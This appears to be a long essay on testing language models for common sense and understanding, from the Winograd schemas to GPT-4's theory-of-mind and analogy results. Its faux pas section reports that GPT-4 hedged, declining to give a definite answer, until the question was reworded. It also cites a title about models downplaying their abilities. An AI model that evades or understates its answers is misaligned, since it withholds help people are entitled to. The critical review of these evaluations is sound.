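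For years, no program did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1%. Vid Kocijan and his co-authors reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group had reached 90.1% by November. Both groups used language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on pronoun problems.

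The 90.1% came from the group that built WinoGrande, a harder set designed for programs that could already solve the originals. Crowdworkers wrote about 44,000 items. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains that a filter then repeatedly trained simple classifiers on a language model's numerical summaries of the sentences and discarded items that most of the classifiers got right. That left 12,282 items. The best program scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, and people scored 94%. The filter removed cues that simple classifiers could find, so subtler ones may have survived. Kocijan and colleagues also objected that many of the crowdworkers' items broke Levesque's conditions.

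### Did the ability arrive, or did the answers leak?

Scores on WinoGrande have continued to rise. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These models are well behind today's best. The scores may have risen because language models acquired the ability the test was meant to measure, or because of contamination, meaning that test items were in the training data. WinoGrande's creators kept the answers to the official test set private, so researchers usually report scores on a set of 1,267 items whose answers are public. Those items may be in the web text used to train models. The original Winograd sentences have been online even longer.

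Contamination can't explain every high score. In June 2019 a model scored 89.0% on about 145 test items based on previously unreleased Winograd sentences, so it could not have memorised the answers from a web page. The standard error is under 3 points, so luck does not explain the score either.

Shortcuts explain some of the success. In the standard set of 273 original sentences, 37 broke the rule against common word pairings. One said that a tree had crashed through a roof and that "it" needed to be repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to loose scoring, leftover cues of this sort and knowledge that had leaked in from the training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these, though they studied only models trained specially on such problems. Leaked knowledge could mean that a model had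 memorised the trophy sentence, which would make its answer invalid. It could also mean that the model had learned from millions of other sentences that large things do not fit into small ones, which is the kind of knowledge the test was meant to measure.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, think language models would probably also solve new schemas on subjects that the collection leaves out, so their verdict doesn't depend on memorisation. They conclude that resolving pronouns never required general common sense. They had assumed that machines would have to use common sense to work out what "it" means, because people do. In 2022 they saw little evidence that language models could reason with common sense consistently, and Hofstadter's prediction looked right to them.

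Kocijan and colleagues wrote that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards common sense. This is strictly true, because one narrow score guarantees very little, but it is a poor guide to the method behind the score. The 2019 programs succeeded mostly because of general training on text, not rules written for pronouns, so the same technique could be used for other tasks. The hand-built entries of 2016 could not be reused in this way. Most contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. A forecaster in 2019 could have learned more from that difference than from the 90.1% score.

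## GPT-3 and LaMDA: claims of understanding, trick questions and critics' failed predictions, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, which took general training on text much further. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and wrote essays, dialogues and parodies on request without extra training for each task. Over the next three years, some people took such text as a sign of understanding or even feeling, while others collected silly answers and concluded that such models would never understand anything.

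### How predicting text produces a conversation

GPT-3 takes in a text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this several hundred times produces a short essay. OpenAI trained the model by adjusting its parameters to make the token that came next in human writing more probable.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. If the model gives token i a probability p_i, then at temperature T the software picks it with probability

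p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The software picks the first 70% of the time when T is 1 and 77% of the time when T is 0.7. As T approaches 0, it picks the first every time. At higher temperatures the same question can get contradictory answers.

A user or developer sets up a dialogue by formatting the text as a conversation, and the model continues it with something a speaker might say next. In magazine interviews, a guest who is asked what she loves about sailing usually does love sailing. The model is therefore more likely to accept an assumption when a question contains one.

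A description of the speaker can work the same way. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* used a prompt saying that the user was talking to the physicist Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who answered clearly and correctly. Answering as Hawking, GPT-3 handled all the common-sense questions taken from a list of GPT-2's failures. The description probably helped, because a correct answer is more likely to follow when the speaker is a famous physicist.

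### GPT-3's reception

In OpenAI's own tests, people correctly identified whether a short news article was written by GPT-3 or a human only about 52% of the time. Hundreds of media outlets covered GPT-3 within months. In September 2020 *The Guardian* ran an essay in which GPT-3 argued that people should not fear AI. The editors had asked for that conclusion, supplied the opening lines and assembled the essay from the best parts of eight attempts.

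Most readers first saw GPT-3's writing through selections like these. In *GPT-3*, Gwern Branwen, an enthusiastic writer on AI, recommended the model's Harry Potter parodies and poems because he feared that the test results in OpenAI's paper would not impress anyone unfamiliar with the tests. He was probably right about his readers, but a good parody is weak evidence of how often a model gets ordinary facts right.

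The philosopher David Chalmers thought GPT-3 suggested a possible "mindless" path to general intelligence, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hype "way too much" and said the model still made very silly mistakes. In February 2021, MIT Technology Review (2021) described GPT-3 as "a microcosm of the best and worst in AI".

### LaMDA and the leading question

Google's LaMDA, announced in 2021, was a language model built for dialogue. Google trained it partly on people's ratings of whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, talked to LaMDA to check whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe it was sentient and told his managers. In June 2022 he took the claim to *The Washington Post* and published an interview with LaMDA.

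Lemoine and a collaborator had conducted the interview over several sessions, which they edited into one conversation. By his account, they altered some of their own questions for readability but none of LaMDA's replies. They could still have chosen which replies to include, and readers cannot tell what original wording each reply answered.

Lemoine's questions are a bigger problem. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (Leivada, Dentella and Murphy, 2023) reproduces a passage in which he told LaMDA he assumed that "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient", and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed and added, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." It had no friends or family, but when asked elsewhere what gave it joy, it mentioned spending time with them.

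When the *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it did not and called itself an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said it had given Tiku the answer she wanted because she had never treated it like a person. If so, its answers to Lemoine could also have been shaped by what he wanted to hear.

Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it and a lot against it. A spokesman added that such systems could talk about any fantastical topic, including what it was like to be an ice cream dinosaur. When the researcher Janelle Shane asked GPT-3 what it was like to be a squirrel, she got the reply that it was very exciting. Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

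The interview could not show whether LaMDA had experiences, because a model trained on human conversation would probably produce the same replies with or without feelings. Lemoine said that his belief rested on his religious convictions and that science had no accepted test for sentience. He was right about the lack of a test, but without one his transcript mainly illustrated the ELIZA effect.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led an AI group at Google, made a more careful case in *The Economist* that month. He wrote that he had felt the ground shift under his feet while talking to LaMDA. In one dialogue, a girl in a playground gives a boy called Mateo a dandelion while glancing at another boy, and Mateo crushes it. LaMDA gave plausible accounts of what each child might think of the others. Agüera y Arcas argued that following such a story requires modelling what people think about one another,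 and that consciousness might develop from applying a similar ability to oneself.

Agüera y Arcas's playground story was better evidence than Lemoine's interview, because a reply about the children could be clearly wrong. But an insider chose the sample, and few outsiders could use LaMDA. The statistics blogger who wrote *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) twice asked Google for unedited output after an earlier article by Agüera y Arcas and got no reply.

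### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

*The Economist* paired Agüera y Arcas's article with one by Douglas Hofstadter, who had predicted in 2011 that brute force would solve the Winograd challenge. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered that the Golden Gate Bridge had made its second trip across Egypt in October 2016, and that fried eggs typically ate toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

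These were leading questions too. Lemoine's assumed that LaMDA was a person, Hofstadter's assumed that the English Channel could be crossed on foot, and both models answered as if the assumption were true. GPT-3's answers to Hofstadter show that it did not check whether a question made sense when it wasn't told to, but they don't show that it was unable to.

A user of the forum LessWrong tested that ability by telling GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real" and questions about real events normally. He reported that it could often tell them apart. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had assessed Cyc, suspected that GPT-3 might instead be separating ordinary questions from unusual ones (Davis, 2022). If so, it would also reject sensible questions about odd subjects, so Davis included such questions in his test.

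Rewording a question could also cause the old failure again. In a widely circulated answer, an early version of ChatGPT credited a German distance swimmer with a record for crossing the English Channel "entirely on foot".

### The octopus argument

Hofstadter inferred an absence of understanding from bad answers. Two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, had argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text could not learn meaning however good its answers were. They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. Meaning was the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it:

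M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intentions, so M is a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and an intention. Understanding an expression means finding the intention paired with it. A language model is trained only on expressions, so they argued that it has nothing from which to learn the pairs.

They illustrated this with a story:

1. A and B, both English speakers, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable.
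2. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding patterns but knows no English and has never seen the islands.
3. O learns to predict how B replies to A.
4. O cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Its small talk satisfies A.
5. A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what a coconut is, but it may get away with praising the idea, because A reads meaning into the reply.
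6. A writes that an angry bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks. O has no idea what to suggest.

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on a version of the bear message and on sums written in words, such as "Three plus five equals", and it did badly on both.

One reply is that the octopus fails because it has overheard too little. The islanders have presumably never discussed bears, whereas language models are trained on text that includes survival guides. Given some worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Chatbots now routinely give sensible advice about bears, but the web has plenty of such advice, so the bear message no longer tests whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem.

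Van Dijk and colleagues offer another reply. They argue that models trained only to predict words still form internal representations of grammar and of relations between concepts, so describing the training goal does not describe everything the model has learned. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2022 supports this. They trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with under 2% error. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit it.

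The Othello network had no access to a board, yet it recovered the board's structure from the form of the game records. Bender and Koller could answer that the network still had not learned that the symbols referred to discs on a table. They also accepted that a model might learn some meaning from text that came with more than form, such as computer programs accompanied by tests of what they should do.

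Whether a model's answers can test the octopus argument depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding requires a link to the speaker's intentions, no number of good answers can refute the argument, since A may always be supplying the meaning herself, but the argument can't predict bad answers either. If understanding means using words correctly in new situations, the argument does predict failures, and its two test prompts were poor choices because models soon handled both.

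### Marcus and Davis's list

In August 2020 Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a critique in MIT Technology Review based on stories they had asked GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide to fit through a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. They concluded that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more", and that more data would make its language more fluent but would not make its intelligence trustworthy.

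Marcus and Davis (2020) published their complete results online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, most of which were the same items run at two temperatures, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the items to be hard and then discarded any that AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, had handled well. The results showed what kinds of mistakes GPT-3 made, but not how often an ordinary user would see them.

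Some of the grading was also debatable. In one item, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the task was to continue a story that was already unrealistic.

Wording also affected GPT-3's answers. When Marcus and Davis described the juice question as a quiz about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. Optimists took such successes as proof that it had the knowledge and had merely misread the task. Marcus and Davis replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge.

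### The list on later models

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried 15 of Marcus's old examples on a newer version of GPT-3. Nine were prompts that GPT-2 had failed in January 2020, and six came from the *Technology Review* article. He reported the results in *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten, where he argued that critics kept finding trivial tasks that AI failed, and that the next model could do them a year or two later.

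Alexander thought the prompts had caused some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell one another in English that they speak it. When Alexander instead wrote that someone grew up in Trenton and asked for their most likely first language, GPT-3 chose English.

Marcus and Davis responded by running 80 items from their full list. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reported fewer bizarre answers but only slightly more correct ones. Some answers had become worse. In 2020, GPT-3 had correctly counted seven frogs when told that two of six left a log and three joined, but now it counted five. Marcus and Davis objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. A model whose answers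 vary will also get some of its old failures right by chance. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested GPT-4, released that March, on Alexander's 15 prompts.

| Test | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, 2020: full list | GPT-3 | 71 of 157 (45%) |
| Davis and Marcus, 2022: most of the list | newer GPT-3 | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2022: GPT-2's failures | newer GPT-3 | 5 to 7 of 9 |
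| Astral Codex Ten, 2022: GPT-3's failures | newer GPT-3 | 4.5 of 6 |
| *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, 2023: the same 15 prompts | GPT-4 | 15 of 15 |

If we treat the two runs of the long list as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the rise from 45% to 50% could easily be chance. GPT-4's result is much harder to explain by chance. One of the 15 prompts, about giving a boy called Jack a top when he already had one, came from a 1972 doctoral thesis. In 2020 Marcus and Davis said it was still beyond language technology, and a model answered it less than three years later.

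The results don't show that size alone made the difference, although Alexander's title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, implied that it would. The newer GPT-3 had also been trained to follow instructions, and the largest such model OpenAI had described was no bigger than the original GPT-3. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander also compared GPT-3 with a five-year-old. The child scored 73% on Marcus's questions, and GPT-3 scored 63%. If these were the same 15 prompts, the gap was one and a half answers. One child is a very small sample, but the result undercuts the idea that only a mind without a model of the world would make such mistakes.

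Marcus and Alexander disagreed less about GPT-4 than their exchange suggests. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. But he gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. Marcus thought large language models would stay inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world unless someone combined them with systems that manipulate explicit symbols.

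### Had the models learned the answers?

A famous failure may disappear because the model has improved or because somebody has fixed its response to that one example. Alexander imagined a new version of ELIZA that no longer greeted a user who typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation. The program would be slightly less silly but would understand no more.

In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was that it depended on whether he had a TV. In March the answer was a sensible warning against it. Some other answers improved overnight, and Smith concluded that OpenAI's 40 contractors were correcting them by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* records that he withdrew the claim after OpenAI denied that it hired people to edit answers.

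The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI used this material to train GPT-3 to follow instructions in general. The company made the retrained model the default in late January, which probably explains most of the improvement by March. The overnight changes could easily have come from random sampling. When a reader of the blog repeated Smith's question about whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, the answers ranged from "a match" to either one.

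GPT-4's perfect score is harder to interpret because OpenAI kept the model's training data secret. Marcus complained that, as a result, nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures. One commenter on the GPT-4 rerun doubted that published failures would help a model much, since blog posts mostly repeated GPT-3's wrong answers. But the *Technology Review* article, published a year before GPT-4's main training data ended, had included better answers to several of the puzzles, such as tipping the table on its side.

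New test items are more informative than the old ones. Alexander paired each of Marcus's prompts with a similar one of his own and found no sign that OpenAI had inserted the originals by hand. Another commenter altered a couple of the examples, and GPT-4 did just as well on them. These checks were small and informal, but they count against the idea that the models had only memorised the originals.

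GPT-3 still failed on other new questions. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) reported mostly wrong answers, though Davis admitted choosing them partly because they were wrong and leaving out about ten correct ones. In one exchange that he and Marcus publicised, GPT-3 answered "nine months" when told to work out step by step when Sally's dead cow would be alive again.

*On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (Collier, Liu and Shareghi, 2022) compared versions of GPT-3 with people in a more controlled test. The models did about as well as people on relations such as synonyms and opposites, but were weaker at ordering things by size.

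GPT-4 could still make mistakes on items similar to the old ones. Marcus and Davis's list had several about eating soup without a spoon. According to xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023), GPT-4 sensibly suggested borrowing a spoon, but also proposed scooping up the soup with a fork or wrapping foil round the prongs. A commenter defended both ideas as better than nothing.

Alexander and Marcus had the same argument about pictures. In June 2022, Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years an image program would correctly draw a set of complicated scenes, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. He claimed victory too early in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, then won in 2025, as he reported on Astral Codex Ten in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but said he needed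 only a few minutes to find new scenes that the same program got wrong. Alexander was right that particular failures would end, though others remained, as Marcus had forecast.

### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder prediction in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

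ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered the question correctly within about a year. Their main training data ended in September 2021, before the interview, so they probably hadn't learned the answer from LeCun's example. But OpenAI added a small amount of later material, which leaves some doubt.

LeCun may have been right that nobody had written down that exact fact, but he assumed that a model therefore couldn't learn it from text. People write about cups sliding off trays and dishes rattling on a moved table, and a model can combine such passages. His broader view, that machines need to learn from video or physical experience to reach human intelligence, doesn't depend on this example, since a model can know that a cup moves with a table and still be bad at much of what a child learns by handling things.

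### Hofstadter changes his mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the book that made him well known, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be intelligent enough to get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter had overestimated how much general intelligence chess required, and for decades afterwards he still expected machines as capable as people to be very far off.

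In an interview published in the summer of 2023, a year after his article in *The Economist*, Douglas Hofstadter said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He now thought machines might soon eclipse humanity and become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. The speed of recent progress had caught him completely off guard and terrified him.

Hofstadter deserves some credit for changing his mind so publicly. His change is evidence that GPT-4 surprised an expert who had expected very little, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen next. He was reacting to rapid progress across many tasks, which is a better basis for a forecast than one good essay, though he offered no test that would show how far machines still had to go. In *The Atlantic* that July, he also complained that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice, about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, sounded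 nothing like him.

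## Psychological tests and professional exams given to GPT-4, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4, the system that alarmed Hofstadter, came out in March 2023 with its scores on many exams. Researchers had usually tested language models on benchmarks written for machines, but now they also used tests designed for people, including a bar exam, puzzles modelled on intelligence tests, and stories used to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken.

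### Why a human test may measure something else in a model

A psychological test uses a small sample of behaviour to estimate something much broader. Filling in the missing corner of a pattern has little practical use, but people who are good at such puzzles also tend to be good at other unfamiliar problems. Psychologists learned this by testing people, so they can use it to interpret a person's score but not a language model's.

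A model can reach a human score in ways that a human can't. Its training data may have included the questions. Even if it didn't, GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it effectively takes a closed-book exam with the books open, as Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. Low scores are ambiguous too. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a model can fail a reasoning test because it lacks a separate skill, such as counting.

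### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, published a report of about 150 pages called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and still incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.

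Bubeck and colleagues worried that GPT-4 had seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they made up many of their own tasks. They asked it to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes, to draw a unicorn by writing code, and to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that nothing would fall. They also asked where Alice would look for a photo after Bob had moved it to another shared folder without telling her. GPT-4 named the folder where she had left it. From this and similar stories they concluded that it had "a very advanced theory of mind", as quoted in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

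"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) reported that GPT-4 planned badly and solved only 58% of arithmetic problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 when it had to answer immediately. When told to write out the steps, it solved nearly all of them.

The range of tasks makes this better evidence than a good essay or a single benchmark. "Sparks" suggests a first step towards general intelligence, and Bubeck and colleagues supported the claim by showing that one method had succeeded at many unrelated things, which is the sort of reason Dreyfus thought such claims lacked. But they chose the examples and judged most of the answers themselves, and they admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. They also used an early version of GPT-4 that was never released to the public, so outsiders could not repeat the tests exactly. The report shows that GPT-4 could do a surprising variety of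 things, but it gives little idea how often GPT-4 would fail at them.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe "theory of mind". The usual test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In a well-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children then have to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble was moved. Children who say the box are answering from their own knowledge instead of Sally's belief.

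In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on theory-of-mind tasks. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of training. He took the tests to be valid, which would mean that the models have theory of mind. If they lack it, he argued, psychologists need to reconsider what the tests have been measuring in children.

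Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which started from one of Kosinski's stories. Sam finds a bag she has never seen before and reads its label, which says "chocolate". The bag is full of popcorn, but she can't see inside. When Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 this story followed by "She believes that the bag is full of", the model assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate", the correct answer, as the next word.

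Ullman then altered the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe the label.

| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The bag holds chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | It holds popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | She cannot tell | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | It holds popcorn | 97% |
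| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | It holds popcorn | 87% |

GPT-3.5 also failed four altered versions of a story like Sally's, in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. When asked where Mark himself thought the cat was, the model assigned "basket" a probability of 99%, although he had just taken it out of the basket. Ullman suspected that the model had picked up a pattern from the many published versions of the task, in which the right answer is usually where the object isn't.

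The result depended on how Ullman asked. He also tried ending the transparent-bag story with "She loves eating", and GPT-3.5 rated "popcorn" more likely, by 58% to 36%. An earlier draft of his paper had reported "chocolate" for this ending too. He traced the difference to an extra space before one sentence of the story. No reader would notice the space, which makes this brittleness stranger than the kind he had set out to show.

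### What should one failure count for?

Ullman argued that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and then fails completely at 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with knowing 99% of multiplication, because it has probably memorised a table.

However, many people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, and Ullman assumed that people would find his altered stories easy.

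*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT models again did badly on alterations of Ullman's kind, but that the 757 people who tried them also failed on half. Some of the stories are confusing. In the version with a transparent box, John comes home and "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that he doesn't know where the cat is. This doesn't excuse GPT-3.5's answer about a bag that Sam had filled herself, but it means we can't assume that anyone with a theory of mind would pass all eight alterations.

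The alterations also require more than reasoning about beliefs. To answer the transparent-bag version correctly, a reader must infer that Sam can see through the plastic and will therefore recognise the popcorn. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to connect seeing a transparent container with recognising its contents. This is still a failure of common sense that will lead a model to misjudge what people know, but it differs from being unable to represent a mistaken belief, and a developer might fix it differently.

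### GPT-4 and the other tests of theory of mind

*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites an early version of Kosinski's study, in which GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 35%. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

The published figure came from a stricter test. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Each task had eight short scenarios, and GPT-4 got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. Some scenarios were controls in which the character was not mistaken about anything, so a model that always assumed the character was mistaken would have failed them. Coin-toss guessing would solve a task about once in 256 attempts. If GPT-4's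 errors were independent, it would need to be right on about 96.5% of scenarios to solve 75% of tasks, because 0.965⁸ is about 0.75.

That rules out the simplest shortcut. The comparison with six-year-olds is less exact, because those children took other versions of the task and did not have to give eight correct answers in a row.

Strachan and colleagues used a wider range of tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about misdirection and similar tricks, and faux pas. They ran each test 15 times on each model in separate chats and compared the results with those of 250 people. Follow-up studies brought the number of people to 1,907. GPT-4 did about as well on new items they wrote for the published tests, which is evidence against memorisation. It scored above people on irony, hints and the stories, and nearly all human and model answers to the false-belief items were correct.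 However, 15 chats with GPT-4 are more like one person taking a test 15 times than like 15 people taking it, so the statistics describe that one system's consistency.

GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually replied (correctly, in a strict sense) that the story did not give enough information to determine what Lisa knew.

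Strachan and colleagues changed the question to whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 then answered every item correctly. Its earlier low score had apparently come from avoiding a definite answer. The same follow-up suggested that Meta's Llama 2 had beaten people on the original faux pas test because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

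### Do the altered stories still work?

Most of the published evidence on Ullman's alterations concerns models from 2022 to 2024. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, still uses GPT-3.5's failure on the transparent bag to illustrate the problem. That failure is a poor guide to how a reasoning model released three or four years later would perform.

Rerunning the old items would not settle the matter, because models may have seen the answers in training. Ullman's paper has been online since February 2023 and prints every altered story in full next to an explanation of the right answer. Ullman foresaw this problem and apologised to later researchers in a footnote. A useful test needs new alterations that are also tried on people.

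A good score on such a test would not resolve Kosinski's dilemma. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to research on animals, where scientists spent decades distinguishing insight into other minds from learned associations. They recommend gradually gathering different kinds of evidence about models in the same way.

Ullman thinks the dilemma is false. What people reasonably infer from words depends on how they think the words came about. A customer may ignore a recording of "have a nice day" triggered by a sensor at a shop door, although it would be rude to ignore a neighbour who said the same. One can therefore trust a false-belief task with children and distrust it with a model trained on vastly more text than any child hears. This is a good reason to be cautious about what is inside the model, but it helps a forecaster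 less, because a model that correctly predicted people's beliefs in all sorts of new situations would be just as useful, or as good at manipulating people, however it did so.

### Letter strings and an unfamiliar alphabet

Analogy puzzles raised the same questions with much less room for ambiguity. Hofstadter had devised puzzles about strings of letters to study how people see that two situations are alike. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Harder versions reverse the target string, double its letters or mix in distracting ones.

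Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of analogy puzzles to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to a late version of GPT-3. GPT-3 did better than the average student, and its accuracy varied by type of puzzle much as theirs did. It also did better than 40 students on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with the last cell missing. Webb and colleagues based these on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses shapes. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

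Melanie Mitchell had worked with Hofstadter to build computer models of letter-string analogies. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell tested whether GPT-3's success on these analogies depended on the familiar alphabet. They gave people and models an alphabet with some letters moved. One version swapped b and u, so the alphabet began a u c d and had b between t and v.

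Suppose b and u trade places in the alphabet, and a u c d changes to a u c e. Then q r s t should change to q r s b, because b now follows t. Someone who answers q r s u has used the ordinary alphabet. In other versions, Lewis and Mitchell rearranged as many as 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols.

On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar, most sharply with symbols. On harder puzzles the gap between people and the models shrank, mainly because people did badly too.

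Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the original experiment. GPT-3's scores matched the earlier ones, but the people they recruited online did better on the simplest puzzles than the Los Angeles students in the original study. Part of GPT-3's original lead may therefore have come from the particular students it was compared with.

### Was counting the obstacle?

In their 2024 reply, Webb and colleagues attributed the failures to trouble with counting instead. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to be bad at counting. To test this, they gave GPT-4 the same kind of puzzle and let it write and run code.

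In one puzzle, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote code to look up the letters' positions, counting from zero, and found that the first string was at 12, 13, 14 and 15 and the second at 12, 13, 14 and 17. It described the rule as moving the last letter two places along. The last letter of k w b f is at position 6, so GPT-4 replaced it with the letter at position 8 and correctly answered k w b t.

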